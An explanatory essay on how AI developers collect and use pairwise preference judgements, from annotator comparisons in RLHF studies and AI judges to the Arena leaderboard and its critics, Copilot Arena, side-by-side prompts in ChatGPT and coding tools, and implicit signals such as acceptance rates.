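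Ranking four responses produces 6 pairs and ranking nine produces 36, so OpenAI's 33,000 prompts would give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The 40 or so contractors had passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

With so few annotators, a reward model might learn their personal habits. Ouyang and colleagues checked this by dividing the annotators into five groups, training reward models on four groups and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by annotators in the held-out group. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the annotators shared. But all the annotators had passed the same screening test, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the models would predict other people's choices.

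Anthropic's annotators talked with the chatbot and chose between two responses at each turn. The conversation continued from the chosen response and typically produced about four comparisons. Bai and colleagues reasoned that human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to express in a choice but hard to turn into a formula. They selected annotators for the quality of their writing instead of checking their choices, because they expected people who wrote interesting messages to be better judges. At one stage, about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers later found that they agreed with the annotators on only about 63% of comparisons, a rate they called poor.

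The annotators also said how strongly they preferred a response. Bai and colleagues used this only to discard the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

In conversations meant to expose harmful behaviour, the researchers had annotators pick the more harmful response, and the chat continued from it. This let annotators draw out the chatbot's most harmful behaviour, but it filled the data with conversations that became more harmful as they went on. The researchers believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend that others have annotators choose the better response.

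Meta's researchers usually showed annotators responses from two different versions of the model and varied how random the responses were, so that the pair would differ. Annotators picked one and labelled it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The researchers say they chose this format mainly to get more varied prompts. They don't explain the connection, but it is probably that annotators can cover more prompts if they read fewer responses to each. Annotators with time to read 90 responses could rank nine responses to each of 10 prompts, which gives 360 pairs, or compare two responses to each of 45 prompts, which gives only 45 pairs. The 360 pairs are closely related, however, and 45 prompts cover more of what people ask.

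Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons. The average response was about 175 words long, so the two responses in each comparison take about 1.4 minutes to read. Reading all of them would take about 33,000 hours, not counting the time spent writing prompts or rereading the conversation.

The reward model predicted annotators' choices more accurately when they reported a stronger preference. On comparisons of helpfulness, it predicted 81% of the choices labelled "significantly better" but only 55% of those labelled "negligibly better / unsure". Meta's researchers argue that accuracy on the clear cases matters most for improving the chat model. Part of the drop is probably because annotators agreed with one another less often when the responses were similar.

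At first, Meta also paid people to write answers for the model to imitate. When the researchers examined 180 examples, they found that the model's own answers were often about as good as the handwritten ones, so they shifted effort from writing answers to comparing them. Handwritten answers become less useful as a model catches up with the writers, but people can still say which of its answers they prefer.

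### What AI judges and automatic checks have taken over

Meta kept the same basic procedure for its next generation of models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators compared responses at each turn of a conversation, and 82% of the comparisons concerned general English. Code made up 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and languages other than English 5%.

Less is known about practice since then. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows how the latest models divide their training between human and AI preferences, and that NVIDIA has released the largest recent human preference datasets of any developer. Many newcomers use AI judgements or a ready-made reward model instead of human comparisons. People now do more of the work that comes before a comparison, such as writing prompts and setting tasks that are still hard for the best models.

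Some pairs need no judge. For a mathematics problem, a program can label a correct answer "chosen" and an incorrect one "rejected". Lambert also describes a way to create pairs for instructions such as "Start each sentence with the letter g." The developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish twice, once with this instruction and once without. The developer then stores both poems under the prompt that includes the instruction and labels the one that follows it "chosen". This costs almost nothing, but the poem that follows the instruction is labeled "chosen" even if it is worse in every other respect.

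For other tasks, developers can give an AI model the prompt, both responses and a set of criteria, and ask it which response is better. When Meta's researchers tried this in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4, it matched their annotators' choices about helpfulness 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for Meta's own reward model. The AI judges described earlier agreed with people about 70% of the time, which is close to how often people agreed with each other in several studies.

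Scoring chatbots with a reward model is attractive mainly because it is fast. In July 2026, Arena introduced scores from a reward model trained to predict its visitors' votes. Arena says this model can rank a new chatbot in under an hour, whereas human votes take days. The site labels these scores as automatic and updates them when enough people have voted. This precaution is sensible because the reward model may score an unfamiliar style inaccurately and will tend to repeat the voters' biases.

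AI judges are also biased towards their own answers. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. For example, if people chose a model's responses in 30% of comparisons, a judge with this bias would choose its own in 51%. Some of this preference may be justified, since Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that judges often favour their own answers because those answers are better. They also found that the preference does harm when the judge has made a mistake. A model that has wrongly learned that a landlord must give 30 days' notice will probably prefer an answer containing that error, even if the developer repeats the comparison many times. A judge from another company may not share the mistake, although models trained on similar text may make similar errors.

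Developers can also combine human choices with automatic criteria. In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on five million of its visitors' votes together with explicit rubrics. One of these generators, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's own ranking. That ranking is based on the same kind of votes, so the result shows that Arena's voters like the images this method produces, but not how useful the images are elsewhere.

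### Testing a candidate against the current model

Before releasing a new model, a developer can have staff or annotators compare its answers with the current model's in a blind test, with the answers anonymous and in random order.

The test prompts should be new to the candidate, or it may win by having learned them. Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Those customers had written their prompts for models like InstructGPT, which might put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the test with prompts written for GPT-3. They also hired annotators who had produced none of the training data. The results were similar each time.

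A model's win rate depends on its opponent. The largest InstructGPT model's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen introduction that showed it how to follow instructions. On the Bradley–Terry scale, InstructGPT's lead fell from 1.7 to 0.9, so prompting GPT-3 better removed about half of the apparent improvement.

An overall win rate can also hide a loss on one kind of task. Suppose 80% of the test prompts are everyday questions and 20% ask for code. A candidate that wins 60% of comparisons on everyday questions and 35% on code has an overall win rate of 55%. Programmers would be worse off, and if half the prompts asked for code, the overall win rate would be below 50%. Reporting each kind of task separately solves this, but each one then needs enough comparisons of its own.

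Rare failures are harder to detect. By the earlier calculation, about 780 comparisons are enough to detect a true win rate of 55%. If the candidate gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 answers, a test of this size has a 46% chance of containing no example of it. If one does appear, it lowers the win rate by at most about 0.1 percentage points. To find such failures, a developer has to look for them directly.

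Besides collecting preferences, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to mark specific faults in each response. In tasks that called for using only the text provided, such as summarization, InstructGPT models made something up about 21% of the time, compared with about 41% for GPT-3. A developer can use these rates to judge whether a model is acceptable for a given use, but can't learn them from a win rate.

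A high win rate is also easy to overinterpret. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant, and annotators preferred the chatbot's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time. The researchers warn that this may not reflect performance on real tasks. Blind comparison is good for the narrower purpose of finding out whether people like those testers would prefer the candidate's answers on similar prompts. If the candidate wins clearly, costs no more and passes separate checks for errors and safety, that is a good reason to release it.

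### Arena and its critics

Public comparison sites such as Arena fall between paid testing and ordinary use. Visitors are unpaid, but they can use the models for free, and they know the site exists to compare models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site shows the models' names after each vote and counts only votes that people cast before seeing the names.

By mid-2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, or one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some of its modes do not ask for a vote. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses the ranking. Some of the labs that Arena ranks also buy evaluations from it.

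Arena reports Bradley–Terry scores on the scale used in chess. A model that leads another by D points should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the best-known criticism of the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked for Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. They examined data on two million comparisons and 243 models, and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model without having to publish the scores. Meta had tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

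A company that publishes only its best result benefits from luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was consistent with chance. That is true, but a company could benefit from the same chance variation by testing repeatedly. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Such a lead corresponds to winning only 53% of comparisons, but it could move a model up several places because so many models have similar scores.

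Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about how large the advantage was in practice. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that this gain disappears as people vote on the released model.

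Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck, but not the effect of choosing the version that Arena's voters like best. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different tests, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Arena considers it a benefit that companies can find their best version this way. Whether it is depends on how well voters' preferences match what other users need, since length and formatting influence votes. In April 2025, Arena acknowledged that Meta had customised the version of Llama 4 on its leaderboard to appeal to human preferences, and said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

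The researchers also objected to how Arena shares its volunteers' data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Another 8.9% went to fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights. Arena complained that the researchers had undercounted open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. The researchers' two categories add up to 38.6%, so the dispute is largely about what counts as open.

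Access to Arena's data may help a company do well on the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that this test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment does not measure the gain on the live site. The result still suggests that a model can learn to do well on the kind of prompts Arena collects without becoming much better in general.

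Arena has since changed some of its rules. In 2025, it promised to mark a score as provisional if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model tested anonymously before release has only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on the released version. The site also publishes a list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

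Companies can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its score is public. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and suggested limiting each company to three versions at a time. New and leading models still appear more often than others. Arena adjusts its calculations so that this does not bias the scores, but the adjustment does not give other companies more data. The minimum for a listing is now 1,000 votes, which leaves a margin of error of about 22 points, although Arena typically collects more.

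Arena has also started to measure qualities that votes don't capture. In July 2026, it added a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference. It doesn't use pairwise votes for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Instead, it gives each session to one randomly chosen model and scores what happens during the task, including whether the user reports success. Agents on the site use tools such as web search more than 16 times in an average session, and few visitors would want to check two such pieces of work to cast one vote.

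### Why two answers are acceptable here

Paid annotators are hired to read both answers and aren't waiting for either one, so the second doesn't get in their way. It can also help them notice an omission they would otherwise miss. The developer can also give them instructions, reference material and extra time.

Careful comparison depends on fair pay and working conditions. Anthropic's annotators told Bai and colleagues that some models responded slowly, which reduced their hourly earnings, and the researchers raised the pay. The researchers also found it easier to encourage careful work on a site where they could pay by the hour instead of by the task. Some of the text that annotators read is unpleasant. In 35% of Meta's safety comparisons, both responses were unsafe.

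Annotators usually don't know the situation behind the question. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had to infer from the prompt what the customer wanted. They told annotators to skip very unclear prompts, which avoids guesswork but also removes requests that only the customer could have judged. Annotators who write their own prompts know what they meant, but they may have invented the problem for the task. For example, someone who asks for a cake recipe just to compare two answers probably won't test the recipes by baking them.

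Annotators also don't bear the consequences of a bad answer. Bai and colleagues told their annotators that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and the annotators often preferred responses with links that didn't work. A user who needed the linked page would have discovered the problem by clicking the link.

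## What happens when a product asks its users to compare

Developers can collect judgements from the people who asked the questions by showing them two responses side by side in the product and asking which is better. Comparing the responses takes users time, and they may not judge carefully.

### Which products ask

Most chatbots show one answer by default and add a second only occasionally. ChatGPT presents the pair with the question "Which response do you prefer?" *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes a version that also says the responses may take a moment to load. The practice is several years old. *Stupid Feature*, another complaint on the forum, compares it unfavourably with the buttons in Bard, as Google's chatbot was then called. Users often call these comparisons A/B tests, but in an ordinary A/B test each user sees only one version.

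Google also asks users to compare responses in AI Studio, a website where programmers try out its models. According to Google's *Feedback*, a page about the data the company collects there, users "might occasionally see" two responses side by side. Choosing between them is voluntary. When a user chooses, Google records the conversation, any files in it and both responses. Google asks users not to give feedback on conversations that contain sensitive or confidential information.

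Image generators such as Midjourney are the main exception, since their users choose among several pictures as a matter of course.

Some coding tools let programmers start a comparison themselves. In January 2026, Cognition introduced Arena Mode for its code editor Windsurf (*Wave 14*, 2026). Arena Mode ran two AI agents on the same task and hid the models' names until the programmer picked a winner. Cognition has since renamed the editor Devin Desktop and no longer lets users start conversations with Cascade, the agent that Arena Mode used. The ranking based on Arena Mode votes stopped on 30 June, according to Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026). Cursor, a rival editor, has a /best-of-n command that gives one task to several models so that the programmer can choose the best result.

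| Product | What the user sees | Who starts the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Two answers to some prompts | OpenAI |
| Google AI Studio | Two answers to some prompts | Google |
| Midjourney | Several pictures for every request | Midjourney, by default |
| Windsurf's Arena Mode | Two agents working on one task | The user |
| Cursor's /best-of-n | One result from each model | The user |

### Copilot Arena

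The most detailed public record of comparisons inside a working tool comes from Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*. They built a free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that suggests code as people type. It showed two suggestions from different models, one above the other, instead of the usual one. Pressing Tab inserted the top suggestion and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and each insertion counted as a vote. Programmers could also ignore both and keep typing.

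The researchers put the two suggestions in random order and showed neither until both were ready, so that a faster model had no advantage. If the suggestions were identical, the programmer saw only one copy. The models' names appeared only after the vote.

Over three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions from 10 models to 1,642 users, who cast 11,604 votes. That is about seven votes per user and one vote for every 390 suggestions. The low rate doesn't show how many people disliked seeing two suggestions, because users of such tools ignore many suggestions and the total may include some that arrived after the programmer had kept typing.

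The votes covered work that other coding tests miss. Only 18% of the tasks involved designing algorithms, the usual subject of those tests, and many of the others involved web pages or server software. The ranking of models from these votes had almost no correlation with the rankings from most standard coding tests, but a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's ranking for code. These correlations are rough because they cover only 10 models, but they support the main argument for asking users, which is that people's judgments of models on their own work may differ from the results of tests written in advance.

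Users chose the top suggestion 86% of the time, which is the main problem with the data. The order was random, so the top suggestion was no better on average than the bottom one. Chi and colleagues considered whether people were pressing Tab out of habit, but argued against this because even choosing the top suggestion was not instant. The median user took 6 seconds to choose the top suggestion and 9 seconds to choose the bottom one.

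In six seconds, a user can read two short pieces of code, or read just one and check that it fits. Another result suggests that many users read just one. When users chose the bottom suggestion, they took longer if the two suggestions were similar, as one would expect of people looking for differences. When they chose the top one, similarity did not affect how long they took.

### Why a later analysis dropped most of the votes

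*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, March 2026) used the Copilot Arena votes to test whether AI judges could predict programmers' choices. The researchers kept only votes for the second (bottom) suggestion, reasoning that people might accept the first without properly looking at the other, whereas someone who chose the second had probably considered both.

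Discarding 86% of the data can help. To see why, suppose some users always take the top suggestion, while the rest compare the two suggestions and choose each position equally often. If the top suggestion wins 86% of the votes, the users who never compare must have cast 72% of them, because 72 plus half of the remaining 28 is 86.

Now suppose that the users who compare prefer model A to model B 60% of the time. The others favour each model equally often, because the order is random. A's overall win rate is then

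0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 60% = 52.8%

By the earlier formula for sample size, detecting a true win rate of 60% takes about 190 votes, but detecting 52.8% takes about 2,500. Votes for the bottom suggestion all come from people who compared, so if the developer keeps only those votes, A's win rate is 60% again. They make up 14% of the total, so under these assumptions the developer needs to collect about 1,400 votes to get 190 of them, compared with about 2,500 if they keep every vote.

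The published scores fit this account. The best and worst of the 10 models differ by 0.22 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so the best would win only about 55% of votes against the worst. If 72% of voters never compared, those who did would have preferred the best model about 70% of the time. The scores could also be close because the models were nearly equal at completing a few lines of code, and the votes alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

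Mittal and colleagues also had annotators judge 30 of the retained pairs. The annotators' majority agreed with the original programmer on 25 (83%), so votes for the second suggestion seem to reflect differences that other people can see. The researchers did not run the same check on votes for the first suggestion, so it is still an assumption that those votes are less informative. The filter may also favour pairs in which the second suggestion was clearly better, since programmers might not have pressed the less convenient keys for a small advantage.

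### Waiting for the slower answer

A product that shows two answers together has to wait for the slower one. If each model independently has a 50% chance of finishing within one second, there is only a 25% chance that both will.

Chi and colleagues found that programmers were less likely to accept either suggestion when the pair took longer to arrive. The slower models may also have written worse code, which could explain some of the decline. But someone who is typing will often have moved on after a second or two, and the researchers treated delay as a serious threat to the data.

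Their solution was to show fast pairs more often. Ten models make 45 possible pairs, and from past records the researchers estimated how long each pair would take. They then chose pairs with probability

P(pair) = e^(θ/τ) / (the sum of e^(θ/τ) over all pairs)

A program adjusts θ for each pair to reduce the expected wait, so faster pairs get higher values. When the number τ is large, every pair appears about equally often, and when it is small, the fastest pairs dominate. With τ between 5 and 10, the researchers cut the median wait by a third, from 1.61 seconds when all pairs were chosen equally often to 1.07. Slow models appear less often as a result, so their scores are less certain.

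The problem takes a different form in chatbots, which usually display an answer as the model writes it, and the user can start reading at once. Holding back both answers until they are complete, as suggested earlier for prefix bias, would make the user wait.

Cognition chose to let speed affect votes in Arena Mode, where programmers could vote for the first agent to finish without waiting for the other. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* gives the results of the 40,000 votes cast in the first week. Fast models did surprisingly well. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Cognition concluded that speed decided the vote on many tasks because the first result was good enough.

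This is a reasonable way to find out which model people would rather work with, but it doesn't show which model writes better code, because a programmer who votes early hasn't seen the second result. Cognition also sells a fast model of its own, SWE-1.5, which ranked above Claude Haiku 4.5 in those results. The company acknowledged how this looked and published its margins of error.

### Reading twice

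For written answers, the largest measurable burden on users is usually the extra reading. At 240 words a minute, a second answer of 400 words takes about 100 seconds to read. If the slower response also takes 5 seconds longer to finish and the user needs 10 seconds to decide, the comparison adds nearly two minutes to a task that would have taken 100 seconds of reading. Across a million comparisons, users would spend about 28,000 hours reading the second answers.

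Most users probably don't read both answers in full. They can skim the second, or read the first and choose it if it seems good enough. This takes almost no effort, but the developer learns little about the second answer from the vote, as seems to have happened with many votes in Copilot Arena.

Layout can make the answers harder to read. David Young's forum post *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* describes using ChatGPT on an iPad, where the two answers appeared in narrow panes that cut off the edges of the text. Young had to scroll sideways repeatedly to read either one. When short of time, Young skipped the question or picked an answer at random.

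Posts like this can't show how common such problems are, since satisfied users rarely post about a feature. They do show how a comparison can fail, and we can calculate how much a given failure would matter. If a fifth of choices are random, a true win rate of 60% appears as 58%, and the developer needs about 1.6 times as many votes to detect it. A company with millions of users can easily collect that many. Random picks are therefore weak evidence that the data are useless, though they are a better reason to think the layout wastes people's time.

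Skipping is harder to correct for. If people in a hurry skip the question and people with time answer it, the votes will over-represent readers with patience for long answers. Collecting more votes from the same kind of people won't fix this.

### Deciding between similar or bad answers

In Copilot Arena, users took longest to choose the bottom suggestion when the two suggestions were most alike. Users may thus spend the most effort on the choices that matter least to them, and from which the developer learns little.

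*Stupid Feature* gives an extreme case in which the two answers were practically the same except that one began with a capital letter. Copilot Arena avoided the simplest version of this problem by showing identical suggestions only once. A chatbot could also withhold near-copies and count them as ties, which would give the developer nearly the same information without asking users to compare. But a small change in wording can matter a great deal, as when two recipes differ only in the oven temperature.

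In the same post, the user complains of having to choose between two wrong answers. A "neither" option, like the one some annotators get, would keep the record accurate, but the user would still not have a usable answer.

A choice can also affect the rest of a chat, because the chosen answer normally becomes part of the conversation and later answers build on it. Someone might prefer the explanation in one answer and the example in the other, but has to continue from only one. Young suggests letting users combine the two or ask for a new answer. This would suit users better, but a request to combine two answers is harder to turn into a score than a simple choice.

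### Whether two answers are too many

Choice overload, which people who object to these prompts sometimes cite, is the idea that a large selection makes people less willing to choose or less happy with what they pick. The best-known experiment on it gives no reason to think that two options are too many. In that study, published in 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper compared shoppers at a stall with 6 jams and a stall with 24. Shoppers who stopped at the smaller display were much more likely to buy a jar, and even that display had three times as many options as a choice between two answers. Later reviews found that the effect is far from universal even with large selections.

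Two options can be enough to make people hesitate when each has something in its favour. In 1992, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine a shop with a CD player on sale. Students were more likely to put off buying when the shop also had a second attractive player at a different price, although they could have ignored it.

Another user in the *Stupid Feature* thread describes something like this. The user could not decide between two different answers, so they reloaded the page and asked for a new response, which once led to a message about reaching the hourly limit. This is only one person's account, and choosing between chatbot answers usually matters less than buying a CD player. The amount of reading is a separate problem, since one long answer can be more tiring to read than two short ones.

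### Losing the thread

A side-by-side prompt can interrupt a task. Young complains that it broke concentration during research and long planning sessions. A programmer tracing an error, for example, may have to stop to judge the answers and then remember where they were. The time taken to vote would not include the time needed to recover, but a developer could estimate the delay by comparing how quickly users return to work after seeing one answer or two.

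The interruption matters more when the subject is painful. Young describes a late-night conversation about end-of-life planning and a father's Alzheimer's disease that ChatGPT interrupted with a request to compare two responses. Young had turned on Temporary Chat and found the request shocking. A system that detects sensitive topics might prevent some of these interruptions, but it would make mistakes and would have to analyse sensitive conversations to recognise them.

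Google's request not to submit sensitive material protects users who know about it and remember it in time. It also means that before choosing the better answer, they have to consider whether anything earlier in the conversation should stay private, because their vote will share that too.

In *Recent messages gone after the "i prefer this response*, several ChatGPT users report a more serious loss. They say earlier messages disappeared after they chose an answer. One estimated losing a few hundred messages, going back about a month, and another reported losing about two weeks of consulting work. A reply in the style of customer support acknowledged a few similar reports and told users to contact OpenAI. The thread doesn't establish whether the choice caused the loss or only coincided with it. If it did cause the loss, OpenAI could fix the software without giving up comparisons. Still, a product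 that shows two possible continuations of a conversation has to store both and discard one correctly, which isn't necessary when there is only one answer.

People respond differently when they have asked for alternatives. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a user who used to generate several versions of an answer and pick the best complains that the older versions are no longer available. This user did the same extra reading that others resent, but chose when to do it and wanted the result. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, another user objects to unpaid testing and deletes the chat whenever the request appears. An off switch would satisfy that user and still let others compare answers if they like to.

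### Generating two answers

If two models cost the same to run, each comparison doubles what the developer pays for a response, even if the user doesn't vote. Most suggestions in Copilot Arena led to no vote, so the cost of each vote included hundreds of suggestions that nobody chose.

When Cognition launched Arena Mode, it promised to charge the same for two runs as for one, a discount of about half. Windsurf's later guide to the feature, *Arena Mode*, describes charging for both runs, so a request sent to a 6-credit model and a 4-credit model costs the user 10 credits. Under those terms, the programmer pays for the second answer as well as judging between the two.

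That can still be worthwhile if the second answer helps, and Cognition argues that it often does, because a programmer who can choose the better of two attempts should get better code. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of solving a problem and they succeed independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. The programmer gets the full benefit only if they recognise the working solution. If they pick at random, their chance of getting a working solution is still 60%, but they have paid for two attempts. The agents may also tend to fail on the same problems, which would make the chance that at least one succeeds lower than 84%.

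Programmers seem to disagree about whether comparing outputs is worth it. In *What's the point of multiple agents?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user says that different models have different strengths and that using multiple agents lets people find the best result quickly. The next person replies that they don't see the value.

### Why pictures are the easy case

Most of these drawbacks are small for pictures, which people can take in at a glance. Users also benefit from seeing several versions, because a request such as "a lighthouse in a storm" leaves the composition, colours and mood open. They may not know what they want until they see the options.

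A picture also has no effect until somebody uses it, so the user can ignore the rejected versions without undoing anything. The main remaining drawback is having to generate the extra images, but the user gets something in return.

Arena ranks agents without pairwise votes, but it does collect them for images. According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), Arena added "image battles" in October 2026 to Agent Mode, the part of its site where people use agents. For suitable requests, the user gets two images and votes for one.

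Some pictures are hard to compare. A diagram of the heart may look convincing but have the valves in the wrong place, and a poster may contain a wrong date. These need the same checking as text, and users who only glance at them will favour the more attractive version.

### Why agents are the hard case

An agent may change files, run programs or use online accounts before the user sees any result. If two agents worked in the same folder, one could overwrite the other's changes, and the user would be judging a mixture of their work. Comparing agents therefore requires giving each one its own copy of whatever it acts on.

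Many programmers keep their projects in Git, which records every version of a file. Git can also create a worktree, an extra folder linked to the same project, where changes do not affect the main copy. Windsurf's Arena Mode and Cursor's /best-of-n gave each agent its own worktree. When a Windsurf user chose one agent, the editor discarded the other conversation and continued from the winner's. Arena Mode worked only with projects that used Git, and by default it copied only the files that Git was tracking. An agent that needed an untracked settings file might therefore fail for a reason unrelated to its ability, unless the programmer had arranged to copy that file too.

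Separate copies prevent interference but leave the programmer with twice as much to review. Arena reports that agents on its site write roughly 1,000 lines of code in a coding session, so comparing two would mean reviewing about 2,000. Conversations in Arena Mode also lasted three to six turns on average, and users could send each follow-up to both agents, which meant reading two replies each time. Visual work is easier to compare. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, Cursor users could preview the rival versions of a web page before choosing one. This makes the comparison more like choosing a picture, but an attractive page may hide faulty code.

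Accounts are much harder to copy. In October 2026, Arena let users connect Agent Mode to services such as Gmail, Google Calendar and the database service Supabase. If a user asks for a meeting with a client and two agents each email an invitation, the client receives both. The user can't take back an email the client has read, as they could delete the losing agent's folder of code. Two agents that book flights could also charge the same card twice.

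Developers can avoid duplicate actions by having both agents stop before they act. The user compares two draft emails, for example, and approves one. This works well when the draft contains everything that matters, but less well for long tasks, because an agent often has to act to discover what to do next. An agent reorganising a database may learn that its plan won't work only from the first error message, after the user has already chosen between the plans.

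A copy of the account filled with invented data would let both agents finish safely. But building one for every service is expensive, and the user, who wanted the real task done, would be judging work on a copy. Running one agent and recording how the task turns out avoids the duplication, but the user can't see what a second agent would have done.

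## What products measure instead

A product that shows one answer at a time can still collect evidence about how well its answers work. Users can give explicit feedback, such as a thumbs up, when the product invites it. Developers can also infer implicit feedback from what users do anyway, such as asking the same question again, and run A/B tests to compare how people behave with different versions.

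| Signal | What the developer observes | Usual inference | Commonest false inference | What it can replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A click on a few replies | The user liked or disliked the reply | Users who didn't click were satisfied | Annotators' ratings of single replies |
| Regenerating an answer | A request for another answer to the same prompt | The first answer fell short | The first answer was wrong | Some pairs for training |
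| Accepting or editing a suggestion | Whether the user inserts it and how much of it survives | The suggestion was useful | The suggestion was correct | Votes between code completions |
| Wording of the next message | Thanks, complaints, corrections, rephrasing | How well the last reply worked | A neutral message means the reply was fine | Annotators' reasons for a choice |
| A/B test | A difference in behaviour between two groups | The new version caused it | The version with the higher numbers gives better answers | Some side-by-side tests before release |

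### Thumbs

A thumbs up or down takes one click, and the user has to read only one answer, but users rarely click. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied an AI assistant inside Google's own code editor. They randomly sampled 372 developers from those who had made more than ten requests in nine weeks. These developers sent about 36,000 messages and gave a thumbs up or down for about 200 of them, or 0.6%.

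The few users who click may not be typical. If 90% of replies satisfy users, but dissatisfied users are three times as likely to click, only 75% of the ratings will be thumbs up, so that figure doesn't show what share of replies satisfy users. An A/B test can still compare two versions fairly if people in both groups are equally ready to click.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about why they give chatbots so little feedback. The researchers describe four barriers. The chatbot loses track of the goal, so correcting it seems futile. Users can't easily check whether a reply is right. They struggle to explain what is wrong, and they give too little detail for the chatbot to act on. One participant said, "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it". Others started a new chat, tried a different model or finished the task themselves.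 Several of the five inexperienced participants hadn't known they could give feedback.

Someone who gives up and repairs an answer by hand thus leaves the same record as someone who was happy with it. Better tools may help. In a second study, 20 people did one writing task with ChatGPT and another with a modified chatbot that let them comment on highlighted passages, undo steps, answer clarifying questions and compare versions side by side when they wanted to. They gave more and better feedback with the modified chatbot. But they had to spend at least 20 minutes on each task, so the study doesn't show whether people in a hurry would use these tools.

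### Regenerated answers

When a user regenerates an answer, the developer has two answers to the same prompt. If the user then continues from one of them, the record resembles a pairwise comparison that the user chose to make.

Regenerating an answer only partly resembles a pairwise comparison. Users often regenerate because they were dissatisfied with the first answer, so the newer one will win more often than it would in a random pairing. Other users want variety. Someone who asks for cat names may request five lists without disliking any. Nam and colleagues suggest testing whether frequent regeneration correlates with frustration before using it as a measure.

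### Accepted and edited suggestions

In a code editor, accepting a suggestion is part of the work, so the product's developers can record acceptances without asking users for feedback. *Measuring GitHub Copilot’s Impact on Productivity* matched usage records from early 2022 with 2,047 survey responses. Programmers accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. Their acceptance rate was a better predictor of how productive they felt than any other measure, including how much of the accepted code remained up to ten minutes later. But the correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rate accounted for about 6% of the variation in how productive they felt.

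A rising acceptance rate may reflect growing trust and usefulness, as GitHub tells customers, but it can also reflect easier suggestions. For example, a tool that offered only closing brackets would have a very high acceptance rate. GitHub acknowledges in *The road to better completions* that a heavy focus on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it also began to count the characters that users accept and keep.

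The acceptance rate also depends on how often the tool makes suggestions. In an A/B test of a new model for suggesting edits, GitHub found that the acceptance rate rose by 26.5% while the model showed 24.5% fewer suggestions. Users therefore accepted about 4% fewer suggestions in total (1.265 × 0.755 ≈ 0.955). The new model may still be better, since it interrupted users less and they hid its suggestions less often, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether it is.

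Developers can build this trade-off into training. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated but follows the same idea. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, which works out to about the same number of accepted suggestions.

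Cursor applies a similar method to its coding agent, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that they turn users' reactions into rewards and can release an improved version every five hours. This keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. In an A/B test, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

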